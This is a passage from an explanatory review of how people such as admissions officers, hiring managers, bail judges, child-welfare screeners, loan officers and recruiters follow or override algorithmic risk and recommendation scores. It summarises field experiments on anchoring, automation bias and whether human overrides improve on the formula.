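For the larger gaps, of four to six deciles, the corrected figures average −0.7 points with a standard error of 0.8, which is weak evidence that officers gave the score little weight. The three-decile result is evidence against this, so the question remains open. A future experiment could hide the score on some applications and record whether officers open it on the rest.

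The result does count against two less reassuring possibilities. Officers might have anchored strongly on the score under time pressure, as people in laboratory studies do, or they might have felt that the algorithm limited their authority and deferred to it. In either case, a higher score should have produced noticeably more admissions.

Several features of this admissions office might have helped officers discount the scores. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where to direct attention and never used it as a cut-off. The officers were experienced, and their profession expects them to exercise judgement. But every officer in the study worked under the same conditions, so the experiment cannot show which of these features mattered, or whether any did.

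Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this also limits how far the result applies elsewhere. An office with less experienced readers or more pressure to follow the software could behave very differently. In some hiring experiments, recruiters have followed the software's recommendations closely.

Lee and colleagues list two limitations besides the setting and the limited statistical power. The models were trained on data from different years, so part of their disagreement reflects changes in the applicants or the university's priorities between those years, and officers might respond differently to models that disagree for other reasons. The estimate also covers only applicants whom the models placed in different deciles. Judging by the admission rates, a little over two-fifths of the people the university admitted had the same decile from both models, and the experiment doesn't measure how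 much their score helped them.

Because applicants compete for places, admissions decisions are not independent of one another, as Dong, Garg and Dean point out in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*. An effect of 0.42 points therefore does not mean that the university would have admitted 60 more people if officers had seen everyone's higher score.

### Information that was not in the file

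Officers may also have had little use for the score because it largely summarised the Common Application, which they could read themselves. If so, information from outside the file should influence them more.

In *Admitting Students in Context*, Bastedo, Bell and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of information at eight selective US universities. Admissions staff re-read about 18,300 real applications from earlier years, some with an added dashboard describing the applicant's school and neighbourhood. The dashboard included a ranking of the disadvantage of those surroundings from 1 to 100 and a comparison of the applicant's SAT score with those of other students at the same high school. The College Board built the dashboard, and three of the seven authors worked there.

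The researchers chose applicants who had been borderline cases, because extra information is unlikely to change a decision that is already clear. Each reader got a random mix of files with and without the dashboard, and nobody re-read a file they had judged the first time. The new recommendations had no effect on the applicants, who had already gone to college.

Overall, the dashboard made no detectable difference to how much an applicant's disadvantage counted. Bastedo and colleagues measured this with odds, the chance of a favourable recommendation divided by the chance of an unfavourable one. Readers already gave disadvantaged applicants better odds than similar applicants from easier surroundings. The dashboard multiplied that advantage by 1.000, or no change, for each step on the 100-point scale, with a standard error of 0.003. But small effects compound across steps, so for two applicants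 50 points apart, the data are still consistent with the dashboard raising the more disadvantaged one's relative odds by about a third. Like the null result in Lee and colleagues' experiment, this one does not rule out effects that would matter to an applicant.

The dashboard seemed to help where its information was newest to the readers. For applicants from schools that sent the university few applications, it increased the reward for outscoring one's classmates. A lead of 100 SAT points was worth about 2 percentage points. The dashboard had no such effect for schools the university knew well. This pattern would be expected if readers respond to information they lack, but it is one favourable result among several comparisons. The disadvantage ranking should also have been more useful for unfamiliar schools, but it made no detectable difference there.

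Bastedo and colleagues also report that the dashboard helped disadvantaged applicants at the four universities with the more holistic processes. That estimate is significant only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence for a finding in their abstract. An earlier simulation with invented applications found a much bigger effect. Officers were 26–28% more likely to admit a low-income applicant when they had detailed information about the applicant's high school.

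The evidence that new information influences readers more than a summary of the file does is therefore suggestive at best. The two experiments are also hard to compare directly because Bastedo and colleagues studied borderline applicants, about 42% of whom got a favourable recommendation. A nudge of the same strength should have changed more outcomes in that group than at a university that admits one in twenty.

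The largest shift in the dashboard study occurred even when staff did not see the dashboard. In the original decisions, an applicant 50 places higher on the disadvantage scale had about 1.35 times the odds of admission of an otherwise similar applicant. When staff re-read files for the study without the dashboard, that ratio was about 1.73. They could still pick up signs of disadvantage from essays, recommendation letters and their own knowledge of the school.

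Bastedo and colleagues think the orientation before the study prompted readers to look for those signs by stressing the importance of context. The low stakes are another possible explanation, since readers were re-reading old files and didn't have to find the money for financial aid. If the orientation was responsible, what an admissions office tells its staff to look for can affect their decisions more than an extra number on the screen.

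## Do overrides correct the score's errors?

Lee and colleagues measured how far admissions officers followed a score, but not whether the officers were right when they departed from it. An officer who sets a score aside protects the applicant only if the score was wrong. The argument that discretion corrects a score's errors depends on three premises: readers know relevant things that the score leaves out, they weigh those things reliably, and they depart from the score mainly where it is wrong. Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A reader may learn of an illness in the family but give it too much weight, or may judge people well in general and still overrule the score where it is right.

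### Meehl's broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when to override a formula. An equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would override the equation. Broken legs are too rare for the equation to include, but their effect on the evening's plans is obvious.

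Application files sometimes contain facts like this. A school counsellor may write that an applicant's grades fell sharply in the term a parent died, and the model that Lee and colleagues tested did not use counsellors' reports.

Most of what readers learn from a file is less clear-cut than the broken leg in Meehl's example. Warm recommendation letters are common, and it is hard to say how much one should raise an applicant's chances. A reader who treats a warm letter like a broken leg will overrule the score too often. Meehl's example shows that a person can know better than a formula, but not how often that happens or whether people can tell a decisive fact from a merely vivid one.

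### Formulas against expert judgement

Psychologists have tested whether experts predict better than a formula by giving both the same information. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, pooled 25 samples from 17 such studies in jobs and education. In each, experts judged people from material such as test scores, interviews and records, and a formula combined much the same material. The researchers then correlated both sets of predictions with how the people later did, where 0 means a prediction is useless and 1 means it is perfect. They tried to ensure that the formula never had information the experts lacked, and in many samples the experts had more.

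| Outcome | Formula, upper estimate | Formula, lower estimate | Experts | People the experts judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 1,156 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 683 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 188 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 471 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 161 |

The lower estimate applies to a formula whose weights come from one group of people and then stay fixed for the next. An institution that keeps refining the weights should get closer to the upper estimate.

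The formula predicted job performance clearly better than the experts did, on either estimate. Kuncel and colleagues describe the improvement as more than 50%, which is right for the upper estimate, but the lower one gives 43%. For advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades, the formula and the experts tie on the lower estimate. The experts did not beat the formula on any of the five outcomes, even though they had extra information.

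Formulas also outperform human judgment in other fields, though by less. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially more accurate in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Kuncel and colleagues think that inconsistency most likely explains why experts predict less accurately than a formula. An expert may, for no good reason, count past achievements heavily for one candidate and lightly for the next. Suppose a hiring panel has the right weights in mind but applies them so unevenly that its ratings correlate only 0.64 with the scores those weights would give. If the deviations are random, the panel's correlation with job performance is 0.44 × 0.64, or 0.28, which is the experts' figure in the table. Averaging the ratings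 of two such panels would raise it to about 0.33 and recover a third of the loss. Kuncel and colleagues recommend averaging several raters' judgments for this reason.

A formula fitted to an expert's past judgements tends to predict better than the expert, because it applies the expert's usual weights every time. The admissions score that Lee and colleagues tested was such a formula, trained on the same office's earlier decisions. Officers who departed from it may have been adding information from the letters or reintroducing the inconsistency that the model had averaged out.

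The academic evidence is more limited than the table suggests. All nine academic samples come from studies published between 1943 and 1972, and only one, of 23 students, used the ratings of an actual admissions committee. The tie on other academic outcomes averages very different results. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with later achievement, while in another sample, faculty ratings of 38 students had a correlation of 0.74, higher than the formula's 0.54.

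A better reply from defenders of holistic review is that these studies leave out much of what a university wants. The academic outcomes were grades, faculty evaluations, exam results and whether students finished their degrees. Nobody checked whether the students improved seminars for everyone else, or later practised medicine in places that had no doctor. A committee that admitted people for such reasons would look bad at predicting grades even if it chose well.

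This argument is a good reason to have other goals, but a weaker reason to pursue them by intuition. Some of the experts in these studies were trying to forecast academic success, so different goals cannot explain why they did worse than the formula. A committee that cares about rural medicine can also rate each applicant's commitment to it and put that rating into the formula. Kuncel and colleagues accept that people are good at collecting information and object only to the way they combine it. A formula does struggle with goals that concern the class as a whole. A university needs its first oboist more than its fifth, so an applicant's value depends on who else gets in, and fixed weights applied to one file at a time cannot account for that.

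These comparisons also mostly leave out people who see a score before deciding. In surveys and focus groups reported in *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022), practitioners said that mixing judgement with a formula gives the best decisions. The paper cites experiments that partly support them, in which people who could adjust a formula's predictions within limits did better than people who relied on judgement alone. But unaided judgement is easy to beat, and the case for overrides requires people to improve on the formula itself.

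### How selective overrides have to be

An override helps when the score was wrong and does harm when it was right. Suppose a yes-or-no recommendation is wrong in 30 of every 100 cases. A reader who overrides a third of the recommendations at random corrects 10 mistakes and makes about 23 new ones.

If a score's recommendations are wrong in 30 cases out of 100 and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer's overrides reduce errors only if the reviewer is more than 2.3 times (70/30) as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the recommendations are wrong in 10 cases out of 100, the ratio has to exceed 9. So as models improve, reviewers have to become more selective about which recommendations they override for their overrides to help.

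It is hard to check whether people are that selective, because outcomes are missing for everyone an employer rejected or a court jailed. Researchers use substitutes for these outcomes, and the reliability of their conclusions depends on how good the substitutes are.

### Managers who overruled a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms worried most about turnover, since the median worker stayed only 99 days. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on which answers had predicted success in the job. Managers saw the colour but could hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired after a site introduced the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired before, which shows that the test contained useful information.

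Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. They divided the manager's total by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and vacancies. This rate averaged 22%.

Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same site and found that workers' stays were 6% to 7% shorter for each standard deviation increase in a manager's exception rate. If managers made exceptions only because they had noticed something the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers. Among the roughly one quarter of workers with data on output per hour, output was no higher for managers who made more exceptions, so these managers do not seem to have accepted shorter stays in return for faster work.

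Hoffman and colleagues could not observe how long passed-over applicants would have stayed in the job, so they looked at those whom a manager passed over in one month but hired later. Greens who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed 14% longer than the red one did, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, a difference that could easily be chance. This comparison may make the exceptions look worse than they were, because managers presumably went back for the best of the people they had passed over, and the ones they never hired might not have stayed as long.

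Hoffman and colleagues did not observe job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after all the green ones had declined would appear to have made an exception. This is less likely in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, and the result held when they looked only at those pools.

The result may not carry over to more complicated work. The jobs studied had one main task, and the managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues cite research finding that reviewers' judgements of scientific proposals contained valuable information that CVs and other metrics did not.

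### Judges who overrode a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) analysed 37,855 decisions by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A formula added up points for facts such as age and previous convictions, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

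The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial, so no other goal could justify an override. Angelova and colleagues contrast this with college admissions, where they say the effect of discretion is harder to estimate because several goals are permissible.

A lenient judge might see more misconduct than a strict one because the lenient judge releases more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had been jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released.

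They could do so because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but the most lenient released over 95% of them and the strictest little more than 70%. The lenient judges' cases thus include released defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, drew a straight line through the points and extended it to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each of a series of risk scores to estimate the misconduct rate under the formula at every level of leniency.

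By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the formula, and the average judge's misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than it needed to be. About 69% did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. If strict judges had been jailing the riskiest people, misconduct should have been less common among the people they released than among those lenient judges released, but it was about equally common in both groups.

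The exact percentages depend heavily on the straight-line assumption. With no assumption about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the formula could be anything from 0% to 98%. The straight line implies that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. Among the 83% who were released, 15.9% did, so the implied rate for those in jail is only about 9%. It would be surprising if judges had jailed people so much safer than the ones they released, although that 9% has a standard error of about six points. The finding that most judges failed to improve on the formula is therefore more believable than the finding that most did worse than chance.

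The remaining 10% of judges did better than the formula and treated equally risky white and non-white defendants more alike. They overrode the formula about as often as their colleagues for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the court could not have identified them by their override rates. Angelova and colleagues suggest that these judges made better use of information the formula lacked, which could include a defence lawyer's account of the defendant's ties to the community.

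The weaker judges also seemed to react to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to jail other people with low risk scores. The better judges largely ignored such cases. Most judges in this court had more information than the formula but apparently used it badly.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

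The most encouraging evidence comes from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where a glitch made the computer show some wrong risk scores. The computer flagged a call when the score for a child's risk of ending up in care was high enough, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged call. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers sent 66% of flagged calls for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

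Workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher and about 30% otherwise. They showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. In a later regression analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues again found that most overrides were appropriate. Where dismissing a call required a supervisor's approval, they also found slight automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

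Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families whose calls the hotline workers dismissed. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore judged the overrides mainly against the score that the computer should have displayed. For calls that did lead to an investigation, they also checked whether a social worker then offered the family services. In the 11 to 15 band, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low and to 15% of the others. This supports the hotline workers' choices, but the comparison excludes the families whose calls they dismissed, and a social worker's decision to offer services is an imperfect guide to whether a child was in danger.

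The glitch also gave the workers an unusually good chance to be right. The computer had often put a zero where a family's records contained something relevant, and the workers could read those records. This resembles Meehl's broken leg example, in which a person can see a specific fact that the calculation missed. The hiring managers and bail judges, by contrast, had scores that were working as designed, and they had to guess where those scores would fail.

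### When buffering is worth having

Readers who discount every score equally reduce the harm from inaccurate scores and the benefit of accurate ones in the same proportion. The job test gives some idea of how much benefit can be lost. At sites where managers made an average number of exceptions, introducing the test was associated with hires staying about 25% longer. The estimates by Hoffman and colleagues imply a gain of only about 9% at sites one standard deviation above that average, and about 45% at sites one standard deviation below it. Sites may differ in other ways too, but managers who made many exceptions seem to have lost much of the test's benefit.

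In the admissions experiment, buffering probably did very little harm. The two models were about equally accurate, so an officer who ignored the difference between the models' scores was ignoring mostly noise. But the experiment could not test whether officers also ignored the scores on which the models agreed. If they did, they may have overlooked strong applicants they would have noticed by using the score.

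A low pass-through is therefore desirable only where the score is wrong, and an average over all applicants combines those cases with the ones where it is right. A university could partly separate them with the kind of comparison that the glitch in Allegheny County made possible. When staff discover that a transcript was entered incorrectly, they can recalculate the score and check whether readers had departed from the incorrect score more often than from correct ones. They could do this without agreeing on which applicants deserved a place.

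## Loan officers and credit scores

Unlike universities, lenders eventually learn whether the people they chose turned out well by a measure that nearly everyone accepts. They can see whether a borrower repays or falls behind, and calculate what the loan earned. Researchers can therefore study whether a loan officer's discretion is profitable, as well as how much it weakens a score's effect.

Repayment is still an incomplete test, because lenders' records show which approved loans went bad but not which refused applicants would have repaid. Profit also measures success only for the lender. An officer may make a loan more profitable by raising the interest rate, but this doesn't protect the borrower from an unlucky score.

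### What loan officers know and what they can change

Credit models work mainly from hard information, such as income, debts and past payments. Loan officers can add soft information. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses officers' notes provided by a Chinese small-business lender to show what this information consists of. One officer recorded that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. A model could use either fact if someone entered it in a standard form, but a person would still have to ask about it and judge whether the daughters were really willing to help.

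People seem to be much worse at using hard information. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, separated the part of loan officers' decisions based on hard information, meaning recorded facts, from the part based on soft information. A machine-learning model substantially outperformed the officers at processing the hard information. Officers are therefore likely to make a decision worse when they re-judge a borrower's accounts, but may improve it when they add something the accounts leave out, and they can easily do both in one decision.

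Loan officers can act on what they know by reversing a recommendation to approve or reject a loan, or by changing its amount, interest rate or length. At commercial banks, managers also raise or lower a firm's risk rating before the bank decides whether to lend, a practice bankers call notching. Most of these changes are matters of degree, so an officer who only partly trusts a model can lend a smaller amount.

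### A machine in place of the underwriter

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied a large American auto lender that launched an automated system in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application to the system or to a human underwriter, an employee who decides whether to lend and on what terms. About 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

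The underwriters' loans had a profitability of 26.4%, and the machine's loans were 2.7 percentage points (10.2%) more profitable. The machine's borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default. They also paid about 0.44 percentage points more interest, so some of the lender's gain came from charging borrowers more.

Because the lender assigned applications at random, these gaps reflect whom each side chose and what terms it offered, rather than a difference in who applied. But only about 7% of the applications became loans, and the experiment cannot show how many of the other applicants would have repaid. The 10.2% increase is also in profit per loan. A lender that charges more may attract fewer borrowers, and its total profit would then rise by less.

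The underwriters' incentives explain part of the gap. Lenders bid against one another for a dealer's customers, and this lender imposed restrictions and a higher rate on high-risk borrowers whose loans exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win bids therefore had a reason to favour high-risk borrowers whose loans were just below that threshold. For those loans, the machine's advantage in profitability grew to 27.9%, and its default rate after three years was 8 points lower. The underwriters may have judged the risk correctly and accepted it to win the business.

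The machine's advantage was also larger for loans whose outcomes were harder to predict, such as those to borrowers with low credit scores and heavy debts. This is the opposite of what we would expect if experience mattered most in difficult cases.

### A slider for adjusting the recommendation

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested a smaller change with 428 suppliers that offer trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods after delivery. The suppliers subscribed to a service whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. The service told them to use it if they had private information about a customer. The other suppliers kept the old screen, and none of them knew they were in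 an experiment.

Suppliers could also depart from the recommended limit without the slider, and before the experiment the amount they lent differed from that limit by 62% on average. But many suppliers needed the service's credit report to document a loan, and some firms required a senior manager's approval for a departure. Moving the slider changed the limit printed in the report, which made a departure easier to justify. After the slider's release, departures grew 18% more among suppliers that had it than among those that did not.

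The suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and they shifted credit towards customers with lower scores without lending more overall. These choices seem to have been good ones, since over the next two months the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more for suppliers with the slider than for those without it. Late payment here is a much milder event than default in the car-loan study, because a payment counted as late within the first 30 days.

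The improvement came from private companies without social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones with accounts, the slider made no detectable difference. Costello and colleagues infer that the models had learned to use sources beyond financial statements, so people have an advantage only when there is very little public information about a company.

The slider led to worse payment among customers that many suppliers competed to serve. Suppliers may have accepted that risk to win sales, since orders rose 68% more for those with the slider. That figure is questionable, because total credit did not grow and the order data came partly from customers' own projections.

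Two months is a short time to judge a loan portfolio. The researchers also did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, so the result for private companies without social media needs confirmation. Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that ran the service.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Someone who is less accurate than a model overall can still improve on it by changing only a few of its answers. So the car-loan experiment, which seems to show that people make lending worse, doesn't contradict the slider experiment, which seems to show that they make it better. In the car-loan experiment, Jansen and colleagues compared a person deciding alone with a machine deciding alone, so an underwriter had to judge every application from scratch, including the ordinary ones that a model handles better. Every supplier in the slider experiment had the machine's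 recommendation, and could leave the slider where it was if they knew nothing special about a customer.

The two studies also mean different things by a difficult case. For Jansen and colleagues, a loan is complex if default is hard to predict from the recorded facts, and an underwriter who reads much the same facts has no obvious advantage. The obscure private companies in the slider experiment were difficult because the model had little data about them. Their suppliers dealt with them regularly, so they could have known things that the model did not. A model's uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to where discretion will help, unless the person deciding has another source of information.

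### Showing officers the algorithm's reasons

Even well-informed officers have to choose which recommendations to change. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, studied that choice in a field experiment where people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm's help. In four conditions, the evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant and either did or did not see the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the improvement varied by condition.

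In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the improvement came from the relatively few cases where evaluators corrected its mistakes. Disagreeing with it too often made decisions worse, as expected when an algorithm is rarely wrong.

Seeing the algorithm's reasons did not make evaluators disagree with it much more often, but it made their overrides more selective. The most helpful sign was what Wang and colleagues call self-contradiction, where the factors behind a recommendation are inconsistent with one another. For example, if an algorithm recommends rejecting an applicant but lists a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main reasons, an evaluator has grounds to doubt that recommendation. Evaluators also disagreed more when they and the algorithm generally weighed cases differently, but this did not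 improve their decisions.

According to Lu, the evaluators' overrides reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. This is close to what institutions promise when they say a person will catch the model's errors. The reduction in wrongful rejections is harder to establish than the effect on risky approvals, because it depends on knowing or estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

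In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a similar result from a related experiment. Evaluators at an Asian microloan company made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) reports that the researchers judged the results by default rates. An explanation may not help much if the evaluator has no other information to check it against.

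How a lender presents an algorithm's output can matter as much as the reasons given for it. In *Does FinTech reduce human biases?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues compared credit scores that officers saw only as advice with algorithmic decisions that took effect unless officers adjusted them. The advisory scores had no discernible effect on the gap between local and non-local borrowers in how much they could borrow against their assets. Under the automatic decisions, officers made only modest adjustments and the gap shrank substantially. The admissions office that Lee and colleagues studied also presented its score as advice, and its officers seem to have made little use of it.

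### A lender that brought its officers back

At the company that Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied, loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then gave officers the final say over the AI's recommendations. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so higher rates could no longer offset high risks, and competition was pushing the company towards small businesses with less informative records. The study covers only loans from 2024, so it does not compare the three periods.

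Under the current system, the model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and decides. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved.

The model had recommended rejecting 60.9% of these borrowers, but officers lent to them anyway. The share of all the model's rejections that officers overrode is unknown, because nobody knows how many they upheld. The officers also gave more generous terms than the model recommended. On average they lent about 162,000 yuan instead of 127,000, at 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and for 25 months instead of 17.

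Chen and colleagues valued this discretion by comparing the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the model's terms would have earned. The officers raised profit by an average of 0.209% of the amount lent, or about 2 yuan per 1,000, but they reduced it on about 43% of the loans. The standard deviation of their effect across loans was about 6%, far larger than the average gain.

Even that small gain is uncertain, because nobody observed what would have happened on the model's terms. Chen and colleagues assume that each borrower would have been just as likely to default, which Liu (2026) calls the most troubling assumption in a discussion of the paper. If an officer lends 200,000 yuan to someone for whom the model recommended 100,000, and the borrower defaults, they assume that the smaller loan would have failed too, although the borrower might have managed to repay it. Their calculation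 therefore understates the harm that officers do by lending too much. It also leaves out the defaults the model would have prevented by rejecting borrowers, because they count those borrowers as defaulting under the model's decision as well.

Chen and colleagues reply that their findings are similar when they leave out loans in default. But this excludes the loans on which an officer's generosity may have done the most damage. Profit is also an especially poor guide to whether this company's borrowers could afford their loans, because the company rarely fails to recover the principal. This is partly because its debt collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying.

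The study is more informative about which decisions went well. The table gives the officers' estimated contribution to profit, as a percentage of the amount lent, on loans with a given feature compared with loans without it.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
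| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Officer approved the loan at one of the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |

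The positive figures fit the idea that officers add value through soft information, but they are sensitive to assumptions about how much borrowers draw. In slides from May 2026, Chen and colleagues test the assumption that borrowers would have drawn the same amount whatever their credit limit, up to the limit the model recommended. Only one of their five measures of soft information remains significant at the 5% level, compared with three in the equivalent main analysis. Most of the negative findings hold up under the same assumption.

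The hometown result deserves particular weight because the company assigns applications to officers at random, so an officer's link to a borrower is largely due to chance. The shared background seems to have made officers too lenient, though it could have given them useful knowledge. Chen and colleagues attribute the result in the last row of the table to officers' distrust of the algorithm in cases that it handles better. But the officers may have been bad at judging complicated debts, as the car-loan underwriters seem to have been.

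In July 2024 the company began to evaluate officers equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their recent loans. Before that, it had not explicitly considered loan quality. Afterward, the contribution associated with family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 points, and the loss associated with hometown ties shrank from 1.57 to 0.31. However, the losses on borrowers with several lenders and on approvals by officers who were behind their colleagues both grew. Around the same time, the company also separated its lending department from the one that sought new business, so the new evaluations may not explain all of these changes.

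The company cannot legally keep data on applicants it rejected, so the study includes none of them. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not affect their estimate of the officers' value, because officers rarely reject an application that the model approves, so nearly all the missing applications are ones that both rejected. Liu suggests that the company report how many model-approved applications the officers rejected. Liu also points out that if officers overrule the model only when they have heard something favourable, the approved loans will make soft information look more valuable than it is across all applicants.

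### Adjustments that a model can reproduce

Soft information best justifies discretion when a model could not have used it. In *Managers Versus Machines*, Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) tested how much of bank managers' judgement a model could copy. They used 37,449 risk ratings that a large American commercial bank gave to 4,414 business customers between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard first rated each customer from 1 (safest) to 15 (riskiest). A manager then reviewed the file and set the final rating. Managers often changed the scorecard's rating, more often raising the risk rating than lowering it.

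Machine-learning models reproduced the managers' choices with more than 95% accuracy. The models relied mostly on financial figures, much as the scorecard did, and gave less weight to qualitative facts such as the quality of the borrower's management. Each customer appears in the data more than eight times on average, which may make their ratings easier to predict than a new customer's.

Predictable adjustments can still be good. The managers may have been applying a sensible rule that the scorecard lacked, such as treating the same debts as riskier in one industry than in another. Harding and Vasconcelos found that risk considerations varied by industry. But once a model can include such a rule, the bank no longer needs a manager to apply it to each file, though it would still need someone to assess the quality of a borrower's management.

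The small part that the models could not reproduce is left to discretion. It may reflect rare facts that no dataset covers, or mostly personal habit, since Harding and Vasconcelos also found that some of the variation in adjustments depended on which manager made them. Repayment records could in principle distinguish the two, but the data contained only 359 defaults, partly because commercial lenders often renegotiate a loan before it fails. The researchers therefore left open whether the managers' adjustments made the ratings more accurate.

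## Recruiters who follow the recommendation

In a 2025 hiring experiment, people sided with the candidates the software favoured up to 90% of the time. By contrast, loan officers at the Chinese small-business lender approved more than 11,000 borrowers whom the model had recommended rejecting, and the admissions officers whom Lee and colleagues studied hardly responded to their score. The hiring and admissions experiments differed in so many ways that both results could be right, even though they seem to contradict each other.

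### How a recommendation takes hold

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number or suggestion one sees. A recruiter who sees "recommend" before opening a CV may form a favourable view and not lower it enough after finding that the applicant lacks a required qualification. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that the interface can also lead reviewers to focus on confirming the score.

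Automation bias is a more basic failure, in which a person accepts an output despite available evidence against it. The recruiter may never open the CV, or may notice a missing qualification and assume that the software has allowed for it. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, so overriding recommendations at random would have worked better.

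Accepting a recommendation can also be a sensible way to save effort. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, the effort of checking a CV properly takes 0.2 off that value, and checking always reveals the right answer. If the software is right 75% of the time, the recruiter does better by checking, because 1 − 0.2 is more than 0.75. If it is right 85% of the time, the recruiter does better by following it blindly. Switching to the more accurate software therefore lowers the employer's share of correct decisions from 100% to 85%. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* develops a fuller version of this argument.

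Time pressure makes it harder to check a recommendation and leaves less time to adjust away from an anchor, as in the laboratory research that Lee and colleagues cite.

People can also rely on a model too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon a model after seeing it err, even when it still outperforms the available human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey documented it in 2015. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than equivalent advice from a person. The same recruiter may do both, trusting a new tool until it recommends somebody obviously unsuitable and then discounting it for months.

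### Better software and less effort

Dell'Acqua tested the effort argument in about 2021 by hiring 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had measured people's numeracy, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Some had no AI. Others had AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and the instructions told them how accurate it was.

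Recruiters spent about 30 seconds on each application with the 75% AI, 19 seconds with the 85% AI, and about 20 seconds with no AI. The difference between the two AIs therefore came mainly from the worse one making recruiters work harder, since the better one did not clearly reduce their effort. The number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application did not differ significantly.

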